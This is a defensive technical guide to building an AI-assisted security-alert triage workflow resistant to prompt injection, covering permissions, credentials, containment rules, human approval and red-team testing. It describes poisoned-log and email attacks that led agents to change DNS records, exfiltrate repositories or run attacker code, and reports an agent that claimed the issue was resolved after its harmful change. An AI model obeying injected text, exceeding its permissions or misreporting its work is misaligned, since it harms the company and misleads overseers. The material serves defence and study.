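According to SC Media, the agent that reviewed the log could read the firewall's records and change settings at Cloudflare, the service that had blocked the request. It mistook the attacker's text for a scanner's finding and, to fix the supposed problem, changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web traffic and email. An attacker could then have rerouted both. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent reported the issue as resolved.

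In laboratory tests, the attack worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, according to Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. A newer model might also resist the attack better.

The number of exposed companies is even less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The article's usage figures are 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. But a company using either service is exposed to this attack only if it has also connected an agent with harmful permissions. Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500.

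Tenet reported the attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and the error-tracking service Sentry in June. Sentry had already acknowledged an earlier version of the attack and added a content filter, according to HEAL Security. None of the three news reports quotes a response from Cloudflare or Datadog. Tenet claims that the platforms accept they can't fix the problem on their end.

In October, Cloudflare (2026) described its own triage service, which collects evidence with deterministic code and gives recommendations to analysts. The model does not make the final decision, but the service is separate from the customer setup that Tenet attacked.

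Tenet argues that the real fix is software that monitors an agent and stops it before a harmful action. A simpler remedy for the Cloudflare attack is to withhold permission to change DNS records, which an agent doesn't need to review blocked requests. Tenet also recommends denying outbound network access by default. This would help against the Datadog and Sentry attacks, in which the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code, but it wouldn't stop the DNS change, because the agent made it through a Cloudflare connection it was allowed to use.

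### Replacing commands with narrow operations

A shell runs any command it receives. Rizwan concludes that letting a model use one while it processes untrusted input is equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access. Removing the shell also prevents the injected repairs that agents attempted in the LogJack tests.

A designer might try to keep the shell and block dangerous commands, but this relies on a complete list of what to forbid. RyotaK's roughly 50 bypasses of Claude Code's permission system suggest how hard that is. The example company should instead write a separate function for each operation it needs, such as this log search:

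```
search_firewall_logs(run, hours_before):
    require run.account == "triage-firewall"
    require hours_before in [1, 6, 24]

    address = run.snapshot.source_address   # not chosen by the model
    start   = run.snapshot.time - hours_before
    end     = run.snapshot.time + 1 hour

    return fixed_log_query(address, start, end, maximum_rows = 500)
```

The model can choose only one of three time periods. It can't search for an employee's name, read another log or request a million rows. The query is also parameterised, so a malformed address can't become a database command.

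The platform's permissions may allow more than the operation requires, as with the GitHub labelling permission that RyotaK criticised. The company can then put its own small service between the workflow and the platform. The service holds the broad permission but accepts only an item number and a label from the approved list. It has to be simple, because any flaw in it would expose the full permission.

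Some work requires running unfamiliar code, such as checking whether a reported bug is real. An analyst can do this on a disposable machine with no credentials, network access or shared storage. The company should treat the output as untrusted input, since the reporter wrote the code that produced it.

### Credentials for a single run

A permanent password or token lets a thief come back long after the vulnerable run has ended. The company can instead use a credential service that works as follows:

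1. The workflow authorises the run and assigns it an account.
2. The credential service issues a token for that account, run and item.
3. The code that performs each operation uses the token, which never appears in the model's prompt.
4. The service revokes the token when the run ends, or after ten minutes if the run crashes.

Google's guidance, as reported by SecurityBrief US, similarly recommends short-lived machine credentials tied to specific code repositories and branches.

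A short-lived token can still be misused during the run. The attack RyotaK described, which uses a stolen labelling token, might take only seconds. Restricting the token to one item would limit this attack, because the thief couldn't edit anything else.

The workflow also needs a key for the model service. A proxy outside the run can add that key to each model request, so code inside the run never sees it. The proxy can also enforce the run's spending limit.

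The company should practise replacing credentials before an emergency. As Cline discovered, a management page may not show every token. After revoking a token, staff should try a harmless operation with it and confirm that the service rejects it.

### Separating caches, storage and networks

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on. Cline's cache was such a mechanism, and a triage workflow is likely to have several others.

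Suppose the example company stores the results of link lookups to avoid paying for the same lookup twice. If any run can write to that store, an attacker who takes over one run could mark a phishing link as harmless for every later email that contains it. Only the code that receives an answer from the lookup service should be able to write to the store, and it should save the answer under the exact link it looked up. Results should expire quickly, since a harmless site may soon host a fake login page.

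Each run should start in a new, unprivileged container (an isolated environment for running software) that the workflow deletes afterwards. The three routes need separate temporary storage. Runs can share approved software packages if they have read-only access and a separate process with no access to reported items adds and updates the packages.

The container's network should allow connections only to the services its operations require. The public form's run doesn't need the log store, so the network should block that connection. Then, if someone accidentally gives the form's account permission to search logs, an attacker couldn't use that permission unless the network rules were also wrong.

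Giving runs separate caches and containers slows them down and raises maintenance costs. Khan argues that for release builds, integrity matters more than saving a few minutes. The same applies to any cache that feeds into containment or publication, but completely separating every routine triage run may not be worthwhile. A company with little time should start by separating the stores that untrusted runs can write to and more privileged programs read from.

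### An approved domain with the wrong account

Many companies restrict outbound traffic to a list of approved domains. Help Net Security describes a test from Mandiant's later report in which this restriction didn't prevent a large leak. The testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed code repositories. They persuaded it that it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled.

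The company had approved GitHub's domain because it used GitHub for its own code. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' GitHub account. The restriction applied only to the domain, so it couldn't allow the company's account while blocking the testers'.

An outbound proxy can make that distinction if it handles the credentials:

1. It removes any credential supplied by the run and adds the company's own.
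2. It permits only listed operations, such as reading from one named repository.
3. It refuses any destination outside the company's account.

The proxy has to read the contents of encrypted requests to do this, so the workflow should send requests through it instead of connecting directly to the service. The company's own credential also needs narrow permissions, or an attacker could use it to make a private repository public.

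Read-only requests can leak data too. SC Media reports that Novee Security found a flaw in Claude Code that let an attacker steal data by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A proxy that only blocked uploads might have let these requests through. The example company should therefore have code build every outgoing request from approved values and not let the model choose a web address.

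Even a legitimate link lookup sends information outside the company. A link in a phishing email may contain the recipient's address, and a link in a genuine email may let anyone who has it reset a password. The lookup code can send only the domain, or a hash of the full link, unless an analyst chooses to reveal more. However, a hash finds a result only if the service has already seen that exact link.

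The broader aim is confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that it can't release the data. A triage workflow can come close to confining a reader with no tools or network access, but every outside lookup weakens that protection.

### Keeping secrets away from public output

Mandiant also describes an agent with a tool that made requests to outside services. The company's testers exploited a flaw in the tool to recover the key the agent used to search service tickets. They could then potentially use that key without going through the agent.

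Removing keys from the environment of a program the agent starts may not protect them. SC Media reports that a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI exposed credentials because an attacker could read the environment of the parent process, the program that started the current one. The run and the services that hold its keys should therefore use separate operating-system accounts, and neither should be able to read the other's memory or files.

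The company also needs to control where output goes. Model responses, error messages and debugging logs can contain private data, and claude-code-action once posted summaries on a public page by default. The public form should reply with a fixed acknowledgement and a reference number, which a separate program with no access to the run's output can send. Any more detailed answer should come from a staff member who has read the ticket.

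Searching output for text that looks like a key can catch accidental leaks, but an attacker can ask a model to encode a key or split it into pieces so that the search misses it. Keeping secrets out of the run avoids having to detect them afterwards.

### Permissions for the example company

The company can now define exactly what each account may do. The closing service and the containment service are separate programs with their own accounts.

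| Action | Kind | Who may perform it | Limits enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search firewall logs | Read | Firewall account | The alert's source address, at most 25 hours and 500 rows |
| Look up a link | Read, but sends data outside | Mailbox account | Links extracted by code, one service, domain or hash only |
| Label an item | Reversible | Firewall and mailbox accounts | The item that started the run and labels from the approved list |
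| Open a ticket | Reversible | All three route accounts | One ticket per run, in the route's own queue |
| Propose closure or containment | Reversible | Firewall account; mailbox account for domain blocks only | The proposal itself changes nothing |
| Close an item | Reversible if someone notices the mistake | Closing service | Only items that meet the company's evidence rules |
| Block a domain | Disruptive | Containment service, after approval | No domains on the partner list; the block expires after 24 hours |
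| Isolate a computer | Disruptive | Containment service, after approval | No critical servers; one computer per approval |
| Run a shell command or change code, DNS records or permissions | Disruptive | No workflow account | The workflow has no function for this |

The containment service receives only the action, the exact target and a reference to the approval, never the text of an alert or report. It checks the approval itself. The partner and critical-server lists are only a second line of defence, because someone will eventually forget to update them.

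Closing an item is the hardest action to classify. An analyst can reopen the item with one click, but has no reason to do so if closing it hid a real attack. The company should therefore control closure more strictly than other reversible actions.

An attacker who takes complete control of a mailbox run can mislabel the reported email, open one misleading ticket that proposes a domain block, and look up the links in that email. They can't read the firewall logs, affect another email or carry out the block. The wrong label could still persuade an employee to trust a phishing page.

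## Requiring evidence and approval before closing or containing

Even with narrow permissions, the closing service can hide an intrusion and the containment service can cause an outage, because hostile text may have influenced the proposals they act on.

In doubtful cases, the workflow should look for evidence the attacker couldn't have written, and refer the case to a person if there is none. A fixed default would be open to abuse. If the workflow contains systems by default, an attacker can cause an outage by making a healthy server look suspicious. An intruder can also avoid containment by adding enough contradictory detail to keep the case in doubt, if the default is to do nothing.

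### What models do with containment tools

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this in a simulator in January. In each episode, an attacker starts with a phishing email, uses a stolen password, spreads to another computer, reaches private data and tries to send it out. The defending model has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain injected text. It can isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. Each of four models played 40 episodes. In February, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) added four more models.

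| Model | Results published | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions preceded by trusted evidence | Violations from context-specific injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | January | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | January | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |
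| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | February | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | February | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 25% |

An episode counts as wrong if the model contained at least one harmless target. Barnes reports that each model identified the real threat when it acted. The harm came from containing harmless targets as well, as when GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked billing and HR domains. Because every episode included a real attack, the test can't show how often a model would contain something during a pure false alarm.

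Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful of January's models mainly because it often didn't act. It contained something in 25 episodes, and 18 of those (72%) included a wrong target, a rate within the other three models' range of 70–83%. In the remaining 15 episodes, it investigated and wrote a report but took no action, and the attacker reached the final stage every time.

The evidence column gives the share of containment actions where the model had first fetched trusted evidence about the target. It doesn't measure whether that evidence supported the action, which may be why Sonnet 4.6 has the best score in that column but one of the worst rates of wrong containment.

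Context-specific injections look like ordinary security material, such as a fake advisory. Crude override attempts rarely worked. A violation is any tool call that contains something found only in the injected text, such as a planted domain name. Blocking that domain and harmlessly searching for it therefore both count as violations.

OpenSec has other limits. It runs no real malware, covers only one common type of attack, and keeps its simulated attacker to a fixed sequence of stages. With 40 episodes, a measured rate of 45% is consistent with a true rate between about 30% and 60%. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) shows that Barnes capped each answer at 600 tokens and didn't request extended reasoning, which may have made some models act more hastily than they would in a real deployment.

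Developers have released several newer models since February, so these percentages may not apply to current models. But the two newest Claude models in the table did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on wrong containment, so a buyer can't assume that a later release will be better at avoiding it. *SecRespond* (2026), a July benchmark of a different task, gave 23 models the disk of a compromised server and asked for a full investigation and repair plan. No model found and fixed everything on any of the benchmark's ten servers.

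### How sure to be before containing

Let p be the probability that the target is really compromised. Waiting costs the company money if the attack is real, and containment costs it money if the attack isn't. Containment is worthwhile when:

p × cost of delay > (1 − p) × cost of wrongful containment

Rearranged, the threshold is:

p > cost of wrongful containment ÷ (cost of delay + cost of wrongful containment)

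If delay would cost $200,000 and wrongful containment $50,000, the threshold is 50,000 ÷ 250,000, or 0.2. The company should act on a one-in-five chance of a real attack. The answer changes greatly with the target, as these illustrative costs show:

| Target | Cost of delay | Cost of wrongful containment | Contain when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal file server | $200,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
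| One employee's laptop | $200,000 | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| Server that takes orders | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | 91% |

RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) cites research suggesting that fully automatic response needs about 99% confidence. By this formula, that threshold is right only if a wrongful containment does 99 times as much harm as delay. That ratio may be accurate for a critical server, but the threshold is far too cautious for a laptop.

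The formula also treats each decision separately. At a threshold of 0.5%, almost any alert would justify isolating a laptop, so an attacker who could trigger alerts on 500 laptops could stop 500 employees from working.

### Who sets the probability

A more basic problem is where p, the probability that an alert is a real attack, comes from. Suppose 2% of alerts of a certain type are real attacks, and text describing a successful theft has appeared 20 times as often in real attacks as in false alarms. If a new alert contains such text, the odds that it is real rise from 2:98 to 40:98. That makes p about 29%, which is enough for the workflow to isolate the file server.

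But the twentyfold difference came from cases in which nobody had a reason to fake the text. Once the workflow acts on that text, anyone who wants the server offline can write it. Text an attacker can write is weak evidence that the server is compromised, so p should stay near 2%. An intruder can also lower p by writing a harmless explanation. If p depends on text the caller can write, the caller controls p, and calculating the threshold precisely doesn't help.

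A model's stated confidence can't replace evidence or approval. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company network and trained small models to triage its alerts. Every trained model stated 0.9 confidence in every answer because its training examples had all contained that number. Canale suggests calculating confidence separately from the text the model writes and calibrating it on alerts with known outcomes, but didn't test this. Calibrating on ordinary alerts still wouldn't address input text written to mislead the model.

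### The containment rule

The example company's containment service should require at least one independent record showing that the exact target meets the condition that justifies the action. A record is independent if nobody who could write to the item could also have written the record. Two alerts that quote the same web request count as one source, and a ticket that summarises them does not add another.

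Attackers can also cause systems to create genuine records. If an attacker emails a link and an employee clicks it, the network log accurately shows a connection to a hostile domain, but this doesn't establish that the employee's laptop is infected. A report from the laptop's security software that a password-stealing program is running would be much stronger evidence. A large response from a web server is useful evidence only if code compares it with the normal size of that page, since a visitor can download a big public file.

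The service checks each proposal in this order:

```
on_containment_proposal(action, target, item):
    records = independent_records(target, excluding = item)

    if target in protected_assets:
        refuse and call the on-call analyst
    if no record in records meets condition_for(action):
        request approval
        stop
    if count(action, last 60 minutes) >= cap(action):
        call the on-call analyst
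        stop

    if action is listed as automatic for this target:
        run(action, target, expires = time_limit(action))
    else:
        request approval
```

Protected assets are targets that the workflow never contains automatically, whatever the evidence. For the example company, they include the order server, the login system, partners' domains and the DNS server, which lets machines find each other by name. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed design for automated response, adds another check by trying each command on a simulated copy of the network. This could catch a dependency missing from the list of protected assets, such as a server that has become the only one providing DNS, but only if the copy is up to date.

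A cap on isolations and an expiry time for each one limit the harm from false containment. If the service can isolate three laptops an hour and each isolation lasts four hours, no more than 12 can be offline at once. An attacker might use up the cap with decoys just before the real attack, so the on-call analyst needs to be able to raise the cap quickly. A fast-spreading infection would require the same ability.

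If isolation expires automatically, a mistake nobody notices does less harm, but a computer that really is infected also gets released. The service should warn an analyst well before the isolation expires so the analyst can extend it.

*SENTINEL-RL* also allows only reversible actions to run automatically, and its agent writes a reversal script for each. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code can reverse the action, so no model needs to write a script. Reversing an action won't recover orders lost in the meantime. The reversal may also fail, because an isolated laptop may be unable to receive the message that releases it, so the company should practise reversing each action on a spare computer.

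### A stricter rule for closing

Closing an item can be compared with the cost of having someone look at it. Closing is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a missed attack < cost of a review

If a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $200,000, the workflow should close an item only when the probability of an attack is below 1 in 4,000. The threshold would be higher for the many alerts that concern less costly attacks. Still, a company that isolates a file server on a 20% chance of attack needs to be almost certain there is no attack before it closes an alert about that server.

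Training can push a model towards a much looser threshold for closing alerts. Canale's reinforcement learning gave a model +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0 for sending a false alarm to review and +0.5 for sending an attack to review. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing earned more on average than review when (1 − p) − p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. In all six training runs tested on unfamiliar types of attack, the model wrongly closed more alerts than before training (43–86%, compared with 36%). Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but couldn't confirm it.

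Models also tend to close alerts when their searches find nothing. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts and a live log system to search. Each design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One design, which chose each search after seeing the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when they returned some. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or computer.

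Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one model investigates, another challenges its conclusion, and a third decides. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity was harmless or completes a thorough investigation. It missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs.

The stricter rule probably explains only part of the result. The judging model overturned 31 conclusions in the main test, all of which had wrongly labeled harmless alerts as attacks, so it never corrected a missed attack. On a smaller set of alerts, the investigating model alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. Its instructions already distinguished an empty search from evidence of harmless activity. The alerts came from a public dataset, nearly all the attacks were two kinds of website scan, and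 nobody had planted text to mislead the models.

Canale tested planted text with an automated attacker that wrote explanations into fields it could control, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Of the cases that Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite model had previously left open, it closed 22% on the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool.

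The most useful defence was a fixed policy that sent the highest-risk alerts to analysts without using the model. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 attacks the system detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which missed none of them, though it missed four attacks in three further periods.

The example company's closing service can apply these conditions:

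- The item is complete, with no truncation, failed lookup or injection flag.
- A record that no outsider could write gives a harmless explanation for this activity at this time, such as a current entry in the list of approved scanners.
- Every required search returned records, or code confirmed that the log was working. An empty result counts only if the log contains other entries for the same computer and period.
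- The alert doesn't involve a protected asset or one of the firewall's most serious rules.
- If a later alert names the same target within 30 days, the service reopens the item.

The workflow could label the alert about the image "Reverse(1)" harmless if the web server's log shows that the server returned an existing image of the usual size. Most reported emails are harder to clear. A lookup that finds no threat in an email's links doesn't show that the email is safe, since a new phishing page may not be on any list yet. The workflow can label an email harmless when the company's mail server has verified that it came from a service the company uses and all its links lead to that service. Otherwise, the workflow should tell the employee that nobody has confirmed the email is safe.

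Analysts should also review a random sample of closed items, which code selects after the items are closed. Suppose the workflow closes 2,000 items a week, including four real attacks, and analysts review 5%. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the four is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Over ten such weeks, the chance of catching at least one attack rises to 87%. Random review can therefore reveal a recurring weakness, but it will usually miss a single intrusion.

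Reviewers should reach their own verdict before seeing the workflow's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which making people decide first reduced their reliance on an AI's recommendation.

### What an approver needs to see

Requiring a person's approval gives little protection if that person sees only the model's account, which an attacker may have manipulated. In the log summary tests by Emerging Evaluations Project, one manipulated summary contained an instruction to report the incident to the attacker's email address, presented as the SOC's own procedure. The summary also mentioned a genuine-looking attack in the logs, so an analyst would have had a reason to take it seriously.

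*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. Eighty volunteers approved or refused actions proposed by an AI office assistant. In one scenario, the user had allowed the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant asked to send the auditor a file, but the request didn't show that the file contained the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

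| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information accounted for most of the improvement. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half of all requests were unsafe. A SOC analyst might see one bad request among hundreds and look less carefully.

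For the example company, a request might look like this:

```
Action:            isolate laptop LT-204 for 4 hours
Effect:            one employee in accounts loses network access
Company records:   02:14  security software found a password stealer running
                   02:16  40 connections to a domain first seen today
Outsider's text:   [hidden until opened; written by the email's sender]
Missing evidence:  link lookup service did not reply
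To undo:           "Release" button, last tested 1 October
```

Code fills in every line from original records, and each record links to its source. Any explanation from the model appears below, labelled as such. The approval covers only this laptop and this length of time, so changing either requires a new approval. The analyst approves through a separate login that the workflow can't use, which prevents the self-approval that the ServiceNow flaw made possible.

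### How well people review

Thurner and colleagues found that over-reliance on the model was a central concern among SOC staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general problem, automation bias, as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable for mistakes.

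Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands for a coding agent. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

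Anthropic was announcing that automated check as its product's new default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an analyst would. But the decline over a session fits other reports. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

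Experts seem to do better, although the studies measure different things. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the 7% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 8.3% of West Point cadets followed wrong advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2% of the general public.

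*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks from their real jobs, and suggests that participants in many other studies had no incentive to check carefully. This is a good reason to expect SOC analysts to check more carefully than paid testers. But triage combines expertise with constant repetition, and none of these studies measured that combination in a SOC.

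The company should therefore ask for approval rarely. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People probably read one important proposal more carefully than the fiftieth routine one, though plans may also need more changes. Combining proposals about the same intrusion in one request would help, as long as the analyst can refuse each target separately.

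### Delay and the actions that can stay automatic

Waiting for approval gives an intruder more time. Suppose containment takes 30 minutes with an analyst's approval and 10 minutes without it, but two of every 16 automatic actions are wrongful. If a wrongful containment costs $50,000, automation is worthwhile only if the extra 20 minutes would cost more than one-seventh of that, or about $7,100.

The cost of delay in the threshold formula should therefore cover only the time until a person would respond. If an unanswered attack on the file server would cost $200,000 by morning, the threshold at night is 20%. During the day, if an analyst responds within 20 minutes and the attack costs $10,000 in that time, the threshold rises to 50,000 ÷ 60,000, or 83%. A company with a quick on-call analyst has much less reason to automate containment.

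The permissions set earlier required approval for every domain block and isolation. With the evidence rule in place, the company can allow two narrow exceptions:

| Action | When it can run automatically | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs, open a ticket or raise an item's priority | Always, within the run's limits | Not applicable |
| Close an item | When it meets every closing condition | An analyst decides |
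| Block a domain for 24 hours | An independent record shows malware contacting it, and the company had no traffic with it before this week | An analyst approves |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop for 4 hours | Its security software reports an active intrusion, and no analyst answers within 10 minutes | An analyst approves |
| Contain a protected asset | Never | Staff do it by hand, with the service's owner |

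An attacker could keep the analysts busy until the ten minutes run out. The evidence rule would still apply, so the workflow could isolate only laptops whose own security software had reported an intrusion, and no more than three of them an hour.

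## Testing with hostile input and watching the live workflow

The example company now has rules for intake, permissions, closing and containment. Rules that work separately can fail together, for instance when a truncated alert is also a duplicate. The company should therefore test a complete copy of the workflow, using the same code and model version as the live one but simulating the systems that the workflow can change.

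### From abuse case to test

Each abuse case becomes at least one test that specifies the caller, the input, the forbidden outcome, and the route the item may take instead. Delivery faults need tests too, because an attacker can cause them.

| Caller | Input | Forbidden outcome | Acceptable route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the website | A web request with a false note of approval beside signs of data theft | The alert closes | A ticket that shows the evidence |
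| Sender of a phishing email | A partner's genuine domain among hostile links | The workflow blocks the partner without approval | A ticket that proposes blocks |
| Stranger without the key | A convincing imitation alert | A run starts | Rejection and a log entry |
| Anyone using the form | An attachment that crashes the parser | Later reports wait unread | Quarantine and the human queue |
| Firewall | The same signed alert twice | Two runs, or none | One run |
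| Firewall | A genuine alert that arrives six minutes late | The alert vanishes and nobody knows | Rejection, a warning to staff and a fresh delivery |
| Anyone using the form | A report that its writer edits during the run | The new text reaches the model | The run assesses the saved copy |
| Firewall | A routine scan by an approved scanner, with complete records | The item goes to an analyst | Automatic closure |

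Software should score each test by checking what changed in the ticket queue, the closing service, the imitation firewall and the record of outgoing traffic. The model's own account isn't reliable enough to use for scoring. In the GhostJacking demonstration, the agent reported the issue as resolved after making the harmful change. Each ticket test should list the facts the ticket must contain, because an attack on a summary often works by getting the model to leave something out.

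Planting fake secrets makes leaks easier to score. *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, puts recognisable fake secrets in a container with no outside connection. The company can plant similar values in its test logs and search every reply and outgoing request for them. An agent might encode a secret before sending it, so any unexpected outgoing request should also count as a failure.

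The test environment also needs checking. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a 2026 evaluation in which a supposedly isolated model could reach the internet. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. The company should block outside traffic at the network level and confirm that the block works before each session. The same commentary recommends recording the version and configuration used in each test, so the company knows which results to discard if someone later finds a fault in the setup.

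### Harmless controls

A workflow that sent every item to analysts would pass all the hostile tests above without saving anyone any work. Only the last row of the table would reveal this problem.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training agents to resist injection, measures three things separately: how often attacks succeed, how often the agent finishes its real task during an attack, and how often it does so without one. The second is easy to forget. In one test, Meta's PromptGuard detector blocked slightly more attacks than the study's own method, but it discarded every document it flagged, along with information the agent needed, so the agent finished only 16% of its tasks. With the study's method, it finished 58%, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

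In triage, the equivalent is a genuine vulnerability report that contains hostile text. The workflow has to resist the text and still send the report to the right queue.

The controls should include harmless items that resemble attacks, such as a real message from the security team saying it has approved a scan, a researcher's report that quotes an injection, or a Persian email with legitimate invisible characters. The test also needs enough controls. UK AISI reports no false positives in any run of its test, which has only ten harmless samples. If those ten were a random selection of harmless tasks, the result would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 26%.

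### Tests without the language model

Some of the most useful tests replace the model that reads the input with a few lines of code that return the record an attacker would most want. Testers can then see what the rest of the workflow does when the model is completely fooled.

For reported emails, the first four fields of the record allow 1,320 combinations. With three possible lookup results (clean, flagged or no answer) and a truncation flag that is on or off, there are 7,920 cases, few enough for code to try them all. If no case leads to an unapproved block or to an employee being told that an unverified email is safe, the company has checked the policy table completely for those fields, and the result still holds if the model changes. The links and addresses in a record are text, so testers can only sample those.

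Simulated models are much less useful for predicting how often a real model will be fooled. Pandey and Bhujang compared GPT-4o mini with a simulated analyst, a program that decides whether each attack succeeds using rates based on earlier research. For labels with no defence, the simulation predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time, but the rate with GPT-4o mini was 0%.

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success rates | Average error |
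|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.22 | 30 percentage points |
| Summaries | 0.42 | 27 percentage points |
| Recommended responses | 0.47 | 22 percentage points |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated rates rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Each figure covers only 16 conditions, so even 0.47 could be due to chance.

The simulation drew on studies of older models that were easier to override. It was nearly right about one important case, predicting 95% success for structural imitation in undefended summaries, where the real rate was 96%. But it underestimated how well that attack would survive the defences. A company that trusted the simulation would have concentrated on direct overrides.

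Pandey and Bhujang call simulations of this kind "hypothesis generators". Developers can use them to come up with attacks to try. Because the simulations give the same answer every time, they also help developers find faults in the test software or in the code around the model. Measuring how often attackers can mislead the real model requires testing it directly.

### What a clean set of tests shows

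If each test has probability p of failing, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
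| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The company needs about 300 tests without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because testers who can stop whenever the results look good will produce misleading figures. If a test fails and developers change the workflow, the count restarts from zero.

A rate just below 1% is still poor protection against someone who can retry, so for the firewall route the company has to rely mainly on the tests that assume the model has been fooled.

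The bound also requires independent tests, so sending one wording 300 times doesn't count as 300 tests.

### Many attacks, few techniques

Even 300 different wordings may all use the same trick, and the bound covers only the kinds of attack the testers sampled. He et al. demonstrated the problem with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11.

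With 40 tasks, that difference could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker result in three of the study's four comparisons. He and colleagues think this is partly because attack tools tend to repeat tricks that work, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording. Help Net Security notes that one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

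Test reports should therefore count techniques separately from successes. *AutoPI* (2026) does this by sorting successful injections into a list of known techniques and measuring how much of the list they cover. It also reports the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within a given number of attempts, which reflects the risk from retries better than a single-attempt rate does. However, the coverage figure doesn't account for techniques missing from the list.

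Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defences they face. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in the results of He and colleagues, who hardened two small models. Ready-made attacks succeeded against these models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks already worked on them without a defence.

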